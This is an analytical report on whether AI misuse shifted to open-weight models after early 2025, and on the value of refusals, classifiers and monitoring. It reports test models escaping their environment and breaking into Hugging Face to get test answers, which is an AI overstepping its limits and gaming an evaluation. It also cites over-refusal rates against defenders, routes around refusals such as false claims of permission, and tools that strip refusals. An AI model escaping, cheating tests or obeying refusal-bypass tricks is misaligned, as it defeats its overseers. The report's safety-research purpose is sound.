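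## Could a shift of misuse to open weights after early 2025 be detected?

The logs of a few careless hackers can't show whether misuse as a whole has moved towards open-weight models since R1 came out. To measure that directly, researchers would need a representative sample of AI-assisted crimes from before and after January 2025, with the model and access route used in each. The public data are much less complete, and most of them cover hosted models far better than self-hosted ones, so even a large shift could be barely visible in them.

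### Threat reports

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google regularly publish accounts of misuse they have found. These can be very detailed, because a company can read the requests people send to its own models. It knows much less about misuse of other models.

Google Threat Intelligence Group has a wider view than most because it also draws on break-ins that Google's Mandiant division investigates for victims, but it can't always identify the model attackers used. In May 2026 it described criminals who planned a mass attack through a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool. Google had high confidence that they had used an AI model because their script had textbook formatting and a made-up severity score. It doesn't believe the model was Gemini, and it didn't name another.

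Since 2025 these reports have given little sign that misusers are leaving hosted models. In February 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that criminals struggle to develop their own models and rely on mature ones such as Gemini. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two Chinese operations that used VPNs to reach ChatGPT, although capable Chinese models were available in China. ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on a dissident for one of them, but wrote comments blaming data centres for high electricity prices. OpenAI says it can't determine why the operators chose an American model.

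But these reports would look much the same if many other misusers had left, because people who leave a hosted model also disappear from its operator's records. The number of published cases also depends on how many investigators a company employs and which cases it chooses to publish. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) point out in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* that AI companies and security firms generally keep the underlying data private, and that security firms have an incentive to present small experiments as a major phenomenon.

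The Chinese developers' silence about criminal use of their models leaves another gap in the public record. Lee, of the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that this silence makes attacks with those models harder to trace and stop. If OpenAI bans a fraudster who then moves to DeepSeek's website, the record may end with the ban. Outsiders such as Unit 42 and TeamT5 find some of these cases, but only when they come across a hacker's files or investigate an attack.

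DeepSeek and the other companies that host Chinese models could close part of this gap by publishing what they find, but even complete reports would not cover self-hosted copies.

### How uneven reporting can hide a shift

An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose there are 1,000 cases of AI-assisted misuse in one year, and open-weight models account for 10% of them. In a later year, open-weight models account for 40%. In both years, 20% of the cases involving hosted models become public, but only 2% of those involving open-weight models do.

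| | Earlier year | Later year, same total | Later year, double the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted cases | 900 | 600 | 1,200 |
| Open cases | 100 | 400 | 800 |
| Published hosted cases | 180 | 120 | 240 |
| Published open cases | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| Open share of all cases | 10% | 40% | 40% |
| Open share of published cases | 1.1% | 6.3% | 6.3% |

Someone who reads only the published cases would see the open share rise from about 1% to 6% and might conclude that open models hardly matter. If total misuse also doubles, the published hosted cases rise by a third, from 180 to 240. Misuse of hosted models then seems to be thriving, even though misusers are moving away from them.

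The bias has a simple form if we use odds, meaning the number of open cases for each hosted case:

published odds = true odds × (share of open cases published ÷ share of hosted cases published)

The last factor is 2% ÷ 20%, or one tenth, in both years. The true odds rise from 1/9 to 2/3 and the published odds from 1/90 to 1/15, a sixfold increase in each case. So if the two publication rates stayed constant, researchers could recover the trend from the published cases without knowing the true level.

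But the rates probably don't stay constant. If investigators get better at recognising open models, so that 8% of open cases become public, the published share rises from 1.1% to 4.3% even though the true share stays at 10%. Chance matters too, because when the count is as small as two, a few extra cases can multiply it.

Nobody knows how often misuse of hosted or open-weight models becomes public. A published open-weight share of 6% would correspond to a true share of 40% if hosted cases were ten times as likely as open-weight cases to become public, but 12% if they were twice as likely.

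### Malware samples

Malware is a useful check on the threat reports because anyone with a sample can study it without the AI company's help. Some malware, such as LameHug, calls a model while it runs and may contain the model's name or an access key for the service.

SentinelLABS, the research arm of a security company, searched a year of uploads for such keys on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files for checking. Its *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild* reports that the search found over 7,000 files with more than 6,000 different keys. Most of these files were not malicious and had merely leaked a key, according to Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*.

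A count of keys by company is therefore a poor guide to what criminals prefer. Fishbein (2026), in *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference*, found 647 keys on VirusTotal, about 62% of them for Gemini. The main reason is that Android developers often leave Gemini keys in their apps. Fishbein also lists five malware families that use a model while running:

| Malware | Model | Type of model |
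|---|---|---|
| MalTerminal | GPT-4 | Western hosted |
| PROMPTFLUX | Gemini | Western hosted |
| LameHug | Qwen2.5-Coder | Chinese open-weight, on Hugging Face's service |
| PROMPTLOCK | gpt-oss-20b | American open-weight, on the infected computer |
| QUIETVAULT | Whatever AI tool the victim has installed | Varies |

Five malware families are far too few to establish a trend. Only one of them, LameHug, uses a Chinese model, and another, PROMPTLOCK, is a prototype by researchers at New York University.

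Searches for keys also undercount self-hosting, since a program that connects to the attacker's own model doesn't need a commercial key. Rubrik Zero Labs' *The Evolving Threat Landscape* reports more than 1,000 malicious programs that call AI services, some of them only as a lure. It says malware authors may start calling the model from their own servers, which would remove the keys from the samples. Finding fewer OpenAI keys could then mean either that criminals had switched to open models or that they had hidden their keys better.

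#### Malware that a model helped to write

Arctic Wolf Labs, another security company's research team, instead looked for signs that AI had written the malware, such as emoji in the code or unusually long comments. It collected 22,331 files from February 2025 to February 2026 and described a "dramatic step-change" in malware output within weeks of R1's release.

The monthly file counts don't establish that misuse shifted to open weights. The series begins after R1 came out, so there are no earlier months for comparison. The number of files jumps from 155 in February 2025 to 1,441 in March, but this may be because the collection was incomplete at first. After that there is no clear trend. The average was 1,867 files a month from March to August and 1,758 from September to February, although several better Chinese models came out during that time.

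The evidence about DeepSeek is suggestive but limited. The analysts reviewed only 92 files by hand, and more than half had names beginning with "deepseek_". They chose the files partly for their distinctive markings, so the result isn't an estimate of DeepSeek's share of all AI-written malware.

Some files also contained citation markers that DeepSeek adds when it searches the web. These suggest that whoever wrote the malware used DeepSeek's own website or app, since a downloaded copy of R1 has no built-in search. If so, it is evidence of a move to another hosted service rather than to open weights.

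#### Samples that never reach a victim

Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) casts doubt on counts of malware files in general. Unit 42 gathered 405 samples with some connection to AI and found only 12 of them on its customers' computers. The rest, about 97%, appeared only on VirusTotal and in systems for testing malware. Many were demonstrations by researchers or files companies submitted to test their own defences, and others were ordinary malware with the name of an AI product. A rising count on VirusTotal may therefore reflect growing interest among researchers more than growing crime.

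Unit 42's data from customers' computers run from December 2024 to June 2025, so unlike Arctic Wolf's, they cover the periods before and after R1's release. But they include only 12 files, which is too few for a comparison. Seven are versions of the ransomware program FunkSec. Its author built them in the first week of January 2025, before R1 was public, so R1 can't have helped write them.

### Exposed servers

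Many people who run models on their own hardware use Ollama, a free program that normally accepts requests only from the same computer. A user can change a setting to accept requests from other computers, and researchers who scan the internet can then find the server.

SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* describes such a survey, carried out in 2025 with the internet-scanning company Censys. Over 293 days, the survey found 175,108 exposed servers in 130 countries. Meta's Llama was the most common model family, followed by Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma2. The order was the same whether the researchers counted servers, observations or days online.

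So a Chinese family was already very popular among people who run their own models, but it had not displaced the American ones. DeepSeek may be more common than the ranking suggests, because a count by family could classify its smaller versions of R1 as Qwen or Llama.

At least 201 of the servers, or about 0.1%, had standard "uncensored" instructions that told the model to drop its safeguards. This count is a minimum because the researchers could read only the instructions that servers revealed. It also excludes models that don't need such instructions because someone had already changed their weights to remove refusals.

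The survey measures exposure rather than misuse, so it includes a hobbyist who changed the setting by mistake but not a criminal who kept Ollama's default. It would also miss most use of the largest models, which need far more memory than a typical exposed server has. The most common models in the survey had 8 to 14 billion parameters.

### Downloads and uncensored models

NIST reported in September 2025 that downloads of DeepSeek models from sharing sites had risen nearly 1,000% since January. This is good evidence that R1 made DeepSeek popular, but very weak evidence about misuse, because one person may download a model many times and a single download may serve thousands of people.

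The figure is more useful as a baseline, since criminal use would have to grow faster than ordinary use to suggest substitution.

Download counts for uncensored models can also mislead. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found 25 uncensored models with more than a million downloads each. One of them, Mistral-7B-v0.1, had over 19 million. It is a general-purpose model from the French company Mistral, and the study counts it as uncensored because it has no built-in moderation. Most people who downloaded it were probably ordinary developers.

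The number of programs built on uncensored models is a somewhat closer measure of actual use. 10a Labs found 1,643 of these programs on the code-sharing site GitHub and classed a quarter as explicitly malicious. The number of new programs rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025.

This series starts before R1, so it could show a jump in January 2025, but growth only accelerated around the middle of that year. 10a Labs links the faster growth to improvements in Ollama, which made uncensored models easier to install. The most popular family, Dolphin, is used in 30% of the programs, and the versions that 10a Labs names are based on Mistral's models rather than Chinese ones.

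Criminals and hobbyists had many more ready-made programs for open models by late 2025, but R1 doesn't seem to have been the main cause. The figures may also be unreliable, because 10a Labs used an AI model to classify the programs and did not have people check the results.

### Criminal forums and incident databases

Criminals discussed their tools online for years before R1, so forum archives offer a long baseline. Hughes and colleagues studied an archive of more than 100 million forum posts and chat messages spanning over 15 years. They found plenty of interest in AI but little change in cybercrime as a result. Most of the criminals who adopted AI used mainstream products rather than tools designed for crime, and beginners often found ready-made scripts more useful than an AI coding assistant.

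Hughes and colleagues also found encouraging evidence that guardrails were limiting new kinds of harm. That counts against the strong form of the substitution argument, because guardrails on mainstream products would not limit harm if everyone they stopped switched to an open model and did just as well.

However, the study covers ordinary online criminals and leaves out serious organised crime and government hackers, who have more money to run large models. People who have found a profitable method also have good reason not to post about it. Hughes and colleagues set out to study interest in AI, its adoption and its economic effects, not the split between open and hosted models. Counting how many posts in the same archive discuss using each model each month could help measure that split.

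*Consiglieres in the Shadow* found 32 listings related to uncensored models on three forums. Experienced members gave beginners instructions and scripts for building cheap substitutes for paid criminal chatbots. People could therefore learn how to switch by August 2025, but 32 listings can't show how many did.

Public databases of AI incidents are of limited help because they rely heavily on news stories, so they miss a fraudster who runs Qwen at home without attracting attention. An increase in entries about DeepSeek may also just reflect greater press interest in it. Databases can introduce errors too, as the OECD's monitor did in its summary of TeamT5's findings.

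### Why a comparison around January 2025 is weak

Even with complete records, comparing misuse before and after R1's release would mix the effect of R1 with the effects of several other changes.

Hosted models improved over the same period, and many more people began to use AI of every kind. Both changes would increase AI-assisted crime even if R1 had never existed. Some hosted safeguards also became stronger, which could drive people to open models that were already available.

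Investigators also looked harder for misuse. SentinelLABS found MalTerminal, possibly the earliest known malware to use a language model, by searching old files with a new method. MalTerminal relies on a part of OpenAI's service that OpenAI has since shut down, so it had probably existed for some time before anyone noticed it. Discoveries like this can raise the count for a year long after it has ended.

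Finally, other open-model releases mattered besides R1's in January 2025. The hackers behind LameHug used a Qwen model that Alibaba had released before R1, and stronger open models kept coming out every few months. If criminals switched to open models as these became good enough for their purposes, misuse would shift gradually, and that would be hard to distinguish from the general growth in AI use.

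### Better ways to detect a shift

#### Following banned users

An operator could list every account it bans for fraud in a given month and look for the same people afterwards. It would need clues that still identify them after the ban, such as phishing domains, cryptocurrency wallets or distinctive code. One suitable group to track is UNC795, a Chinese group that Google says used Gemini several days a week. Gemini refused to create tools that broke its rules, and Google disabled the group's accounts. Investigators could examine the group's later malware for signs of another model.

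OpenAI has followed individual misusers this way, including the user behind the campaign against Japan's prime minister. But companies choose which cases to publish, and they are especially likely to lose track of someone who has moved to a self-hosted model.

A proper study would therefore fix the list of people in advance and report how many it lost track of. Suppose an operator bans 200 fraudsters and later finds 60 using hosted models and 20 using open ones, but can't trace the other 120. The share who switched to an open model could then be anywhere from 10% to 70%. Reporting that wide range would be more honest than reporting 25%, the share among the 80 who were found. Operators may have done such studies privately, since they already hold much of the data.

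#### Comparing strictly and loosely guarded harms

If refusals push people to open models, the open share should rise most for the harms that hosted models block most strictly. Suppose that it rises from 10% to 35% for a strictly blocked harm and from 10% to 20% for a loosely blocked one. General causes such as lower prices would affect both, so the extra 15 percentage points would be an estimate of the effect of the safeguards. (These numbers are invented too.)

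Researchers would need enough cases of each harm, and to know which model was used in each. They would also have to assume that open models had become useful for both harms at a similar pace. Biological weapons are a poor choice for this comparison because there are so few cases and because open models have caught up at different speeds in biology and hacking.

Sexual images offer the closest thing to such a comparison so far. Hughes and colleagues cite a study which found that child abuse communities retrain models partly to get around built-in restrictions. They also describe how, in early 2026, people used the image generator of Grok, a hosted chatbot with very few restrictions on sexual content, to make sexualised images of real people without consent. The two cases support the idea that safeguards affect where misuse happens, but the groups of users and the images they wanted may differ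 in many other ways.

#### Using dated events

A sudden ban or a new classifier has a known date, so researchers can check whether use of open models rises in the following weeks. They would need frequent usage figures from companies that host open models, and a similar group that the change did not affect for comparison. Xanthorox is a good case to study because researchers could test which model the service used before and after Google disabled its accounts.

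Changes in the supply of open models can also help show whether misuse has shifted. In November 2025 a program called Heretic made it possible to remove a model's refusals with a single command. According to 10a Labs, the number of new uncensored models rose from about 89 a month to 338. But the growth in programs that use such models had begun months earlier, so a shortage of uncensored models probably hadn't been holding people back. The data end in March 2026, which leaves little time for a delayed effect to appear.

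#### Sampling seized computers

Police could examine a random sample of the computers they seize in fraud and hacking cases. These computers may contain downloaded models, chat histories and access keys, so this could reveal every access route, including self-hosting. Investigators would have to apply the same checklist to computers from different years.

The sample would not need to be very large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the open-weight share from 10% to 40%, researchers would need about 30 computers with signs of AI misuse from each period. For a rise from 10% to 20%, they would need about 200 from each period.

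The logs that Cisco Talos and OALABS studied are a rough version of this, but they are not a random sample. Police samples would also be biased, because they would include only people who were caught and some of the disks would be encrypted. Cases can take years to reach a laboratory, so a study in late 2026 would cover mostly older models.

### How likely it is that misuse has shifted

Open models' share of misuse has probably grown since the end of 2024. The models have become far more capable, and several hacking groups are known to have adopted DeepSeek. Developers were also publishing about five times as many new programs built on uncensored models each month in late 2025 as in mid-2024, and it would be surprising if misusers had ignored such popular tools. But this conclusion is mainly an inference from supply and popularity, so it deserves only moderate confidence.

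There is also moderate confidence that misusers had not abandoned hosted models by mid-2026, because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all kept finding serious misuse of their models. If misusers had moved entirely to open-weight models, these companies would have had much less to report, even if their selection of cases was biased.

The size of the shift is unknown. The evidence is consistent with open models accounting for anywhere from a small fraction to nearly half of AI-assisted crime, and the share surely differs between hacking, fraud and abuse images. The evidence that refusals caused the shift is even weaker, since low prices, easier installation and the general popularity of Chinese models could explain most of it. Some of the apparent shift to open weights is really a shift to DeepSeek's own hosted service.

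## Did the releases make refusal training and other hosted safeguards pointless?

No, although some of these safeguards are much less useful than they were in 2024. Refusal training does little to stop phishing or propaganda by people willing to try a second model. Classifiers still matter where hosted models have dangerous abilities that open ones lack. Monitoring gives investigators information they can't get from a self-hosted copy. These are rough judgements, because nobody knows how many people switch to an open model when a safeguard stops them.

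### What refusals still prevent

Open models can already write phishing emails, routine malware and propaganda about as well as a misuser needs. For these tasks, o equals h in the formula for harm prevented, so the fraction of the safeguards' value that open models remove, r(o − b)/(h − b), is r. If 70% of the people a refusal stops switch to an open model, the refusal keeps 30% of its earlier value.

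That 30% comes from people who give up. Many of them might not get far with an open model either. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused every plain request in FAR.AI's test, and GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests in CAISI's. Someone who bluntly asks ChatGPT for ransomware and gives up when it refuses could well be refused by an unmodified copy of an open model too.

Slightly more persistent people meet very little resistance. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks it was given by the safety organisation SaferAI, which covered offensive hacking and biology with both harmless and harmful uses. AISI found that V4 Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but that a few repeat attempts got past the refusal.

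Having to switch models may still hinder misusers. Uren describes what happened when Operation Endgame, an international police campaign, shut down services that criminals use to spread malware and steal passwords. Some services were back within months, and criminals also moved to a rival called Rhadamanthys until the police took that down too in November 2025. But the criminals needed time to rebuild their attacks, and the security company Proofpoint found that such operations make criminals distrust each other. Changing models is much easier, though. Agent programs such as Hermes Agent work with many models, so a hacker may only have to change a setting.

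For fraud and propaganda, then, refusals are worth keeping but not worth making much stricter. They stop some careless people and rarely bother legitimate users, as long as the model refuses only openly dishonest requests. Stricter refusals would mostly block persistent people, who are the most likely to switch to an open-weight model.

### Classifiers and new abilities

Classifiers also mainly stop persistent people, who have already used a jailbreak to get past refusal training. They therefore prevent the most harm when the open-weight models these people could switch to are clearly worse.

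The June 2026 dispute over Anthropic's Fable was partly about this question. After the White House imposed export controls on Fable and Mythos, a group of security leaders published a letter opposing the decision. They argued that people could get the same ability from GPT-5.5, from Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models, or from Chinese models such as Kimi 2.7, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). The security expert Alex Stamos added that only the Mythos models could turn a proof of concept, a demonstration that a flaw is exploitable, into a fully autonomous attack.

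If both claims are right, strict classifiers prevented little harm on Fable and a good deal on Mythos. Security professionals use these models at work, so they have an interest in fewer restrictions. But later tests fit the same pattern. GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits, while open models still rarely completed a whole attack.

Operators should therefore review their classifiers whenever a strong open model comes out. Blocking requests for exploits of well-known flaws may soon prevent little harm and mostly annoy security staff. But classifiers still prevent attacks when they block an agent that is working through a company's network step by step, because many people couldn't carry out such an attack with an open model.

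### What operators learn from monitoring

A company that can read the requests sent to its model sometimes learns who an attacker is, who they are targeting and what tools they use. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage operation that used Claude at every stage. Investigators identified more than 20 target organisations, including ministries, embassies and drone manufacturers, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. They also learned one attacker's alias, the names of the group's malware, and how the group had tampered with hotel wifi to infect guests' devices.

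The group had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware and, if so, rebuild it until it went unnoticed. Knowing this helps defenders even if the next attacker uses DeepSeek, because it means they can't rely on recognising known files. Anthropic also shared intelligence with the authorities and other companies where it thought this appropriate.

Bans can improve the other safeguards too. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, and compared their behaviour with MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. It found that attackers were using AI in the later, more complex stages of their operations. It published some of the results in Verizon's annual report on data breaches and used the findings to update Claude's classifiers.

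Operators can even learn what misusers do with other models. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reports that the adversaries OpenAI caught typically planned with ChatGPT and carried out the plan with other models. One Russian influence operation had ChatGPT write prompts apparently meant for another company's video generator. Misusers who move only part of their work to an open model therefore still risk being detected.

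Investigators get none of this from a self-hosted copy, but they have other ways to find attackers. Lee reports that the US Justice Department seized the domains behind a Chinese contractor group's scanning platform and proxy network in August 2026. An attacker with an open model also needs domains and servers, which leave traces. But the contractor group had been operating since 2018, so such investigations can take years.

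#### Refusing or watching

This leads to the objection that strict refusals drive misusers to places where nobody can watch them. In *The safety penalty*, a post for Cisco Talos, Bianco (2026) says state-sponsored hackers "simply moved" to self-hosted models after hosted services banned them. That claim is too general, since the Russian group above and several Chinese ones were still using Claude in 2026. But it may be true of some groups, so it's worth working out when an operator would do better to watch a misuser than to refuse.

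In the earlier example, a misuser causes 10 units of harm with a hosted model, 7 with an open model and 4 without AI, and 60% of those refused switch to the open model. Refusing a misuser therefore leaves an expected harm of 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 4 = 5.8. Letting them continue under observation leaves 10 × (1 − m), where m is the share of the harm that the operator prevents by catching them early. Observation is better only if m is above 42%. If the open model is as good as the hosted one, this threshold falls to 24%. If everyone refused also switches, it falls to zero.

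For hacking, m may often be low. Before Anthropic stopped it, the Russian group took hundreds of gigabytes of data, including more than 300,000 national identity records from one North African agency. A criminal linked to ShinyHunters went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. But Anthropic chose its most notable cases for the report, so it may catch more typical misusers earlier.

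Operators seldom have to make that choice, because they can refuse a request and keep monitoring the account. After ChatGPT refused to help with a campaign against Japan's prime minister, the user came back two weeks later with a status report on it.

### The lag as time to prepare

A safeguard on an ability loses much of its value once open models catch up, but by then hosted models have new abilities that open models lack. With a lag of four months, the safeguards always cover the most recent four months of progress.

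The value of this delay depends on what defenders do with it. Suppose a new ability causes 10 units of harm a month until defenders adapt, which takes them six months. The total harm is then 60 units.

| Situation | Total harm |
|---|---|
| No safeguards | 60 |
| Four-month lag, defenders start at once | 20 |
| Two-month lag, defenders start at once | 40 |
| Four-month lag, but safeguards stop only half the misuse | 40 |
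| Four-month lag, defenders wait for the open model | 60, four months later |

AISI makes this argument about hacking. It describes the lag as time for defenders with access to the best hosted models to act before similar abilities become available without safeguards. It points to advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to invest in basic security and use AI for defence.

Some defenders appear to be using the time. Anthropic and OpenAI, through projects called Glasswing and Daybreak, give selected security firms and researchers access to their strongest hacking models to find flaws in widely used open-source software. In July 2026 the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, disclosed 442 vulnerabilities in three days. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) includes a report that AI tools had probably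 found them, although nobody had confirmed this.

Finding a flaw doesn't protect the people who run the software until they install the fix. If organisations are slow to install fixes, a burst of disclosures could also help attackers, since models such as GLM-5.3 can turn published fixes into working attacks.

Mythos Preview's ability to write exploits also became widely available sooner than Anthropic suggested, in about four months. WIRED's *‘Dangerous’ AI Models Are Coming No Matter What* quotes Logan Graham, who leads the company's red team, urging people in April 2026 to prepare for a world in which the model's abilities would be widely available in 6, 12 or 24 months.

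#### Alexander's argument

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argued in August 2026 that because open models lag behind hosted ones, hosted models give about six months' warning of what open models will be able to do, so there is no need to campaign for a ban on open models now. In his view, societies hate preparing for disasters but react strongly, or even overreact, after the first one. He therefore thinks campaigners should save their influence for dangers that would give no such warning, such as a superintelligent AI that hides its intentions until it can take over.

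For hacking, Alexander expects billions of dollars of damage, followed by panic and a ban. For bioterrorism, he points out that the median non-state attack on Wikipedia's list killed nobody. He thinks AI would make such attackers twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective, so governments would probably see a small AI-assisted attack before a catastrophic one. He acknowledges that attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there might be no small attack first.

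His argument has another, possibly more serious weakness. A government can respond to an attack by banning new releases, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. If the model used in the first attack is good enough for a much worse one, a ban comes too late. This matters more for biological weapons than for hacking, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer than fixing software.

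Alexander also says that the lag has stayed at about six months for several years, whereas AISI found that it had narrowed in hacking. The six months serve as a warning only if hosted models have effective safeguards, because otherwise anyone could use a new model for hacking on the day it came out. Alexander's case for tolerating open models therefore depends partly on companies guarding their hosted ones.

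### The Hugging Face investigation

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was an early warning of the kind Alexander has in mind, and it also showed a drawback of strict safeguards. OpenAI had been testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model could hack. It had reduced their refusals and left out its usual classifiers to measure their maximum ability. OpenAI (2026) says the models used a previously unknown software flaw to get from the test environment to the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test.

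Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of its own AI-based monitoring. Its staff then had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how they first sent the data to hosted models. The data contained real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own servers and finished in hours an analysis that they say would usually take days. This also kept the stolen credentials in the data from leaving the company.

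Critics of strict safeguards quickly cited the case. Soni and Singh quote Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant, who said that restricting defenders while attackers have capable models creates an "asymmetric disadvantage". Bianco calls the burden on defenders a "safety penalty" that attackers don't face.

The case supports the first half of this argument, since the safeguards did block defenders, but it is no evidence for the second half. The attacker was a system belonging to OpenAI, a developer of hosted models, which had deliberately weakened the system's safeguards. It was not a criminal who had avoided safeguards by choosing an open model. Hugging Face didn't know this when it published its account, but it still said that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

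The case also shows that open models can reduce the harm refusals do. Without GLM-5.2 or a similar model, Hugging Face would have lost much more time. Both attackers and defenders can use open models to get around a hosted model's refusal, so it matters which of them can switch to one more easily.

Bianco thinks attackers can switch to open models. He points out that Hugging Face's business is hosting open models, and that most organisations couldn't change models during an attack. Companies may also restrict which software their staff can use, while criminals have no such rules. But most of the hackers whose logs investigators recovered stayed with hosted models, so switching seems to take some effort for attackers too.

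#### How often defenders meet refusals

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests from an American competition in which students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of the requests, GPT-4o refused 10.2% and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 refused 6.6%, counting vague answers as refusals. The rates were highest for tasks that matter most during an attack, such as strengthening a system's defences (43.8%) and analysing malware (34.3%). All three models were released in 2024, so the exact rates may be out of date.

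The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they had permission, compared with 11.6% of other requests. When the researchers removed the claim and tried again, the rate fell to 13.7%, so the claim itself seems to have made refusals more likely. The rate reached 50% when a request contained both the claim and a word such as "exploit", but the study's other figures imply that there were only about ten such requests.

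Cisco Talos and OALABS found almost the opposite in hackers' logs, where falsely claiming permission usually worked. The hackers were using newer models, often through coding agents in long sessions, which may explain the difference. Either way, a claim of permission is a poor basis for deciding whether to help, because dishonest users can make the same claim as honest ones.

#### Vetted access

Operators can instead check who the user is. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access. At the ordinary level, GPT-5.5 won't write an exploit for a published flaw. It will write one for a verified defender to test whether a fix works, but it won't run the exploit against a live target. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive version for a small group of vetted users, will do both. Verified defenders can also have GPT-5.5 analyse malware,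 which is close to what Hugging Face needed, but OpenAI still blocks activities such as stealing credentials and attacking other people's systems.

Vetting could let an operator increase s, the share of misusers its safeguards stop, without refusing as many defenders, because the operator can give verified defenders their own level of access and be much stricter with everyone else. The hacker in Addis Ababa would then have needed a verified account, but he could have stolen one, as he had stolen his copy of Claude. OpenAI requires stronger login protection for its most permissive models, though this may not help if an attacker takes over a computer where the user is already logged in.

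Vetting also helps only those who apply in time. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme after the break-in. According to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), even verified researchers complain that the same request may get a full answer one day and a refusal the next.

Some defenders will prefer open models no matter how well vetting works. Crowdfense, a company that deals in software vulnerabilities, looks for flaws and writes exploits on its own machines to keep the material under its control. An unpublished flaw can be worth millions of dollars. Hugging Face advises other companies to have a capable model tested and ready on their own servers before an attack, and Bianco also recommends a fallback.

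### Which harms the releases affected most

The releases mainly raised o, the harm people can do with an open model. The table gives a rough judgement for four kinds of misuse.

| Harm | Effect of the open models | Value that hosted safeguards kept by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Low-skill cybercrime | o reached h for fraud and simple malware, but not for whole break-ins | Little for fraud, most for complex break-ins |
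| Skilled state hacking | o came close to h for many tasks | Little for refusals, more for monitoring |
| Influence operations | o reached h | Little, except for monitoring |
| Biological weapons | o probably rose, but nobody knows how far | Uncertain, possibly a great deal |

**Low-skill cybercrime.** Hosted models have made unskilled hackers much more dangerous, so safeguards could prevent more harm. In the tests of whole attacks, open models would remove only 15% to 26% of the safeguards' value on a single attempt, even if everyone switched to them. The low value of s is a bigger problem, as the Addis Ababa hacker's case suggests. Better hosted safeguards would probably still prevent a good deal of harm from complex break-ins.

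**Skilled state hacking.** State hackers can run large models, adapt them and take over when a model gets stuck, so r could be close to 1 if hosted services shut them out. They were breaking into networks long before they had AI, so b is high. AI mainly lets them work faster and against more targets. Refusals can't prevent much of this harm now, but as long as these hackers keep using Claude or ChatGPT, monitoring can expose their targets and methods.

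**Influence operations.** Open models can write political comments in good English, but propagandists could already do that without AI. Their difficulty is finding an audience. The Russian operators behind the supposed think tank in Israel used VPNs to reach ChatGPT and asked it to hide any linguistic signs that they were Russian. OpenAI found that the campaign still reached relatively small audiences. Refusing to write the comments would have done little to reduce the harm, but monitoring let OpenAI expose the campaign.

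**Biological weapons.** Open models have come close to hosted ones on written tests, but there is no good evidence of how much either kind helps someone in a laboratory. Strict classifiers make hosted models less useful to biologists, and Alexander notes that Fable was quick to refuse biology questions. But one successful attack could do so much damage that it makes sense to keep them until someone has tested how much the models help in a laboratory, and to exempt legitimate researchers through vetted access.

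## Will weakly guarded near-frontier models keep being released?

These judgements and premise 4 of the substitution argument both assume that open models will keep trailing hosted ones by a few months. That will probably hold for the next year or so. In late 2026 Chinese companies still had commercial reasons to publish strong models, and neither Beijing nor Washington had stopped them. But the companies need American chips and, to a disputed extent, the outputs of American models. By November both were becoming harder to get, so new releases may become rarer and fall further behind.

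If releases stopped tomorrow, criminals could still use models that are already public, such as GLM-5.3 and Qwen. But the gap between those models and the best hosted ones would keep growing, so safeguards on hosted models' new abilities would stay useful for much longer.

### Why Chinese companies publish their weights

A company that publishes a model can still earn money from it. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, points out in Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot can keep selling subscriptions and API access to Kimi K3 after other companies start hosting it. Publishing a model also wins users abroad. Uren quotes Zixuan Li, Z.AI's director of product, as saying in November 2025 that it was "necessary to be open right now for people to use our models".

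The words "right now" suggest that a company might stop publishing once it has enough foreign customers. Some have already tightened their terms. K3's licence puts commercial obligations on larger companies that sell access to the model, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, argues that China wants foreign companies to depend on its models and has begun to charge for them. It adds that state investment funds and subsidised computing power help the leading Chinese developers bear heavy losses. If so, the supply of open models depends partly on whether the Chinese government keeps paying for it.

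Criminals can ignore a licence, but if a developer kept its next model's weights private, they would have to use older models or a service that the developer can monitor.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

A developer can also try to make a model less dangerous before publishing it, as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro in October 2026. During training, the company noticed that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. It traced this to security material scattered through the general data used midway through training, and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning stage, the kind of trial-and-error training that DeepSeek used for R1. Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

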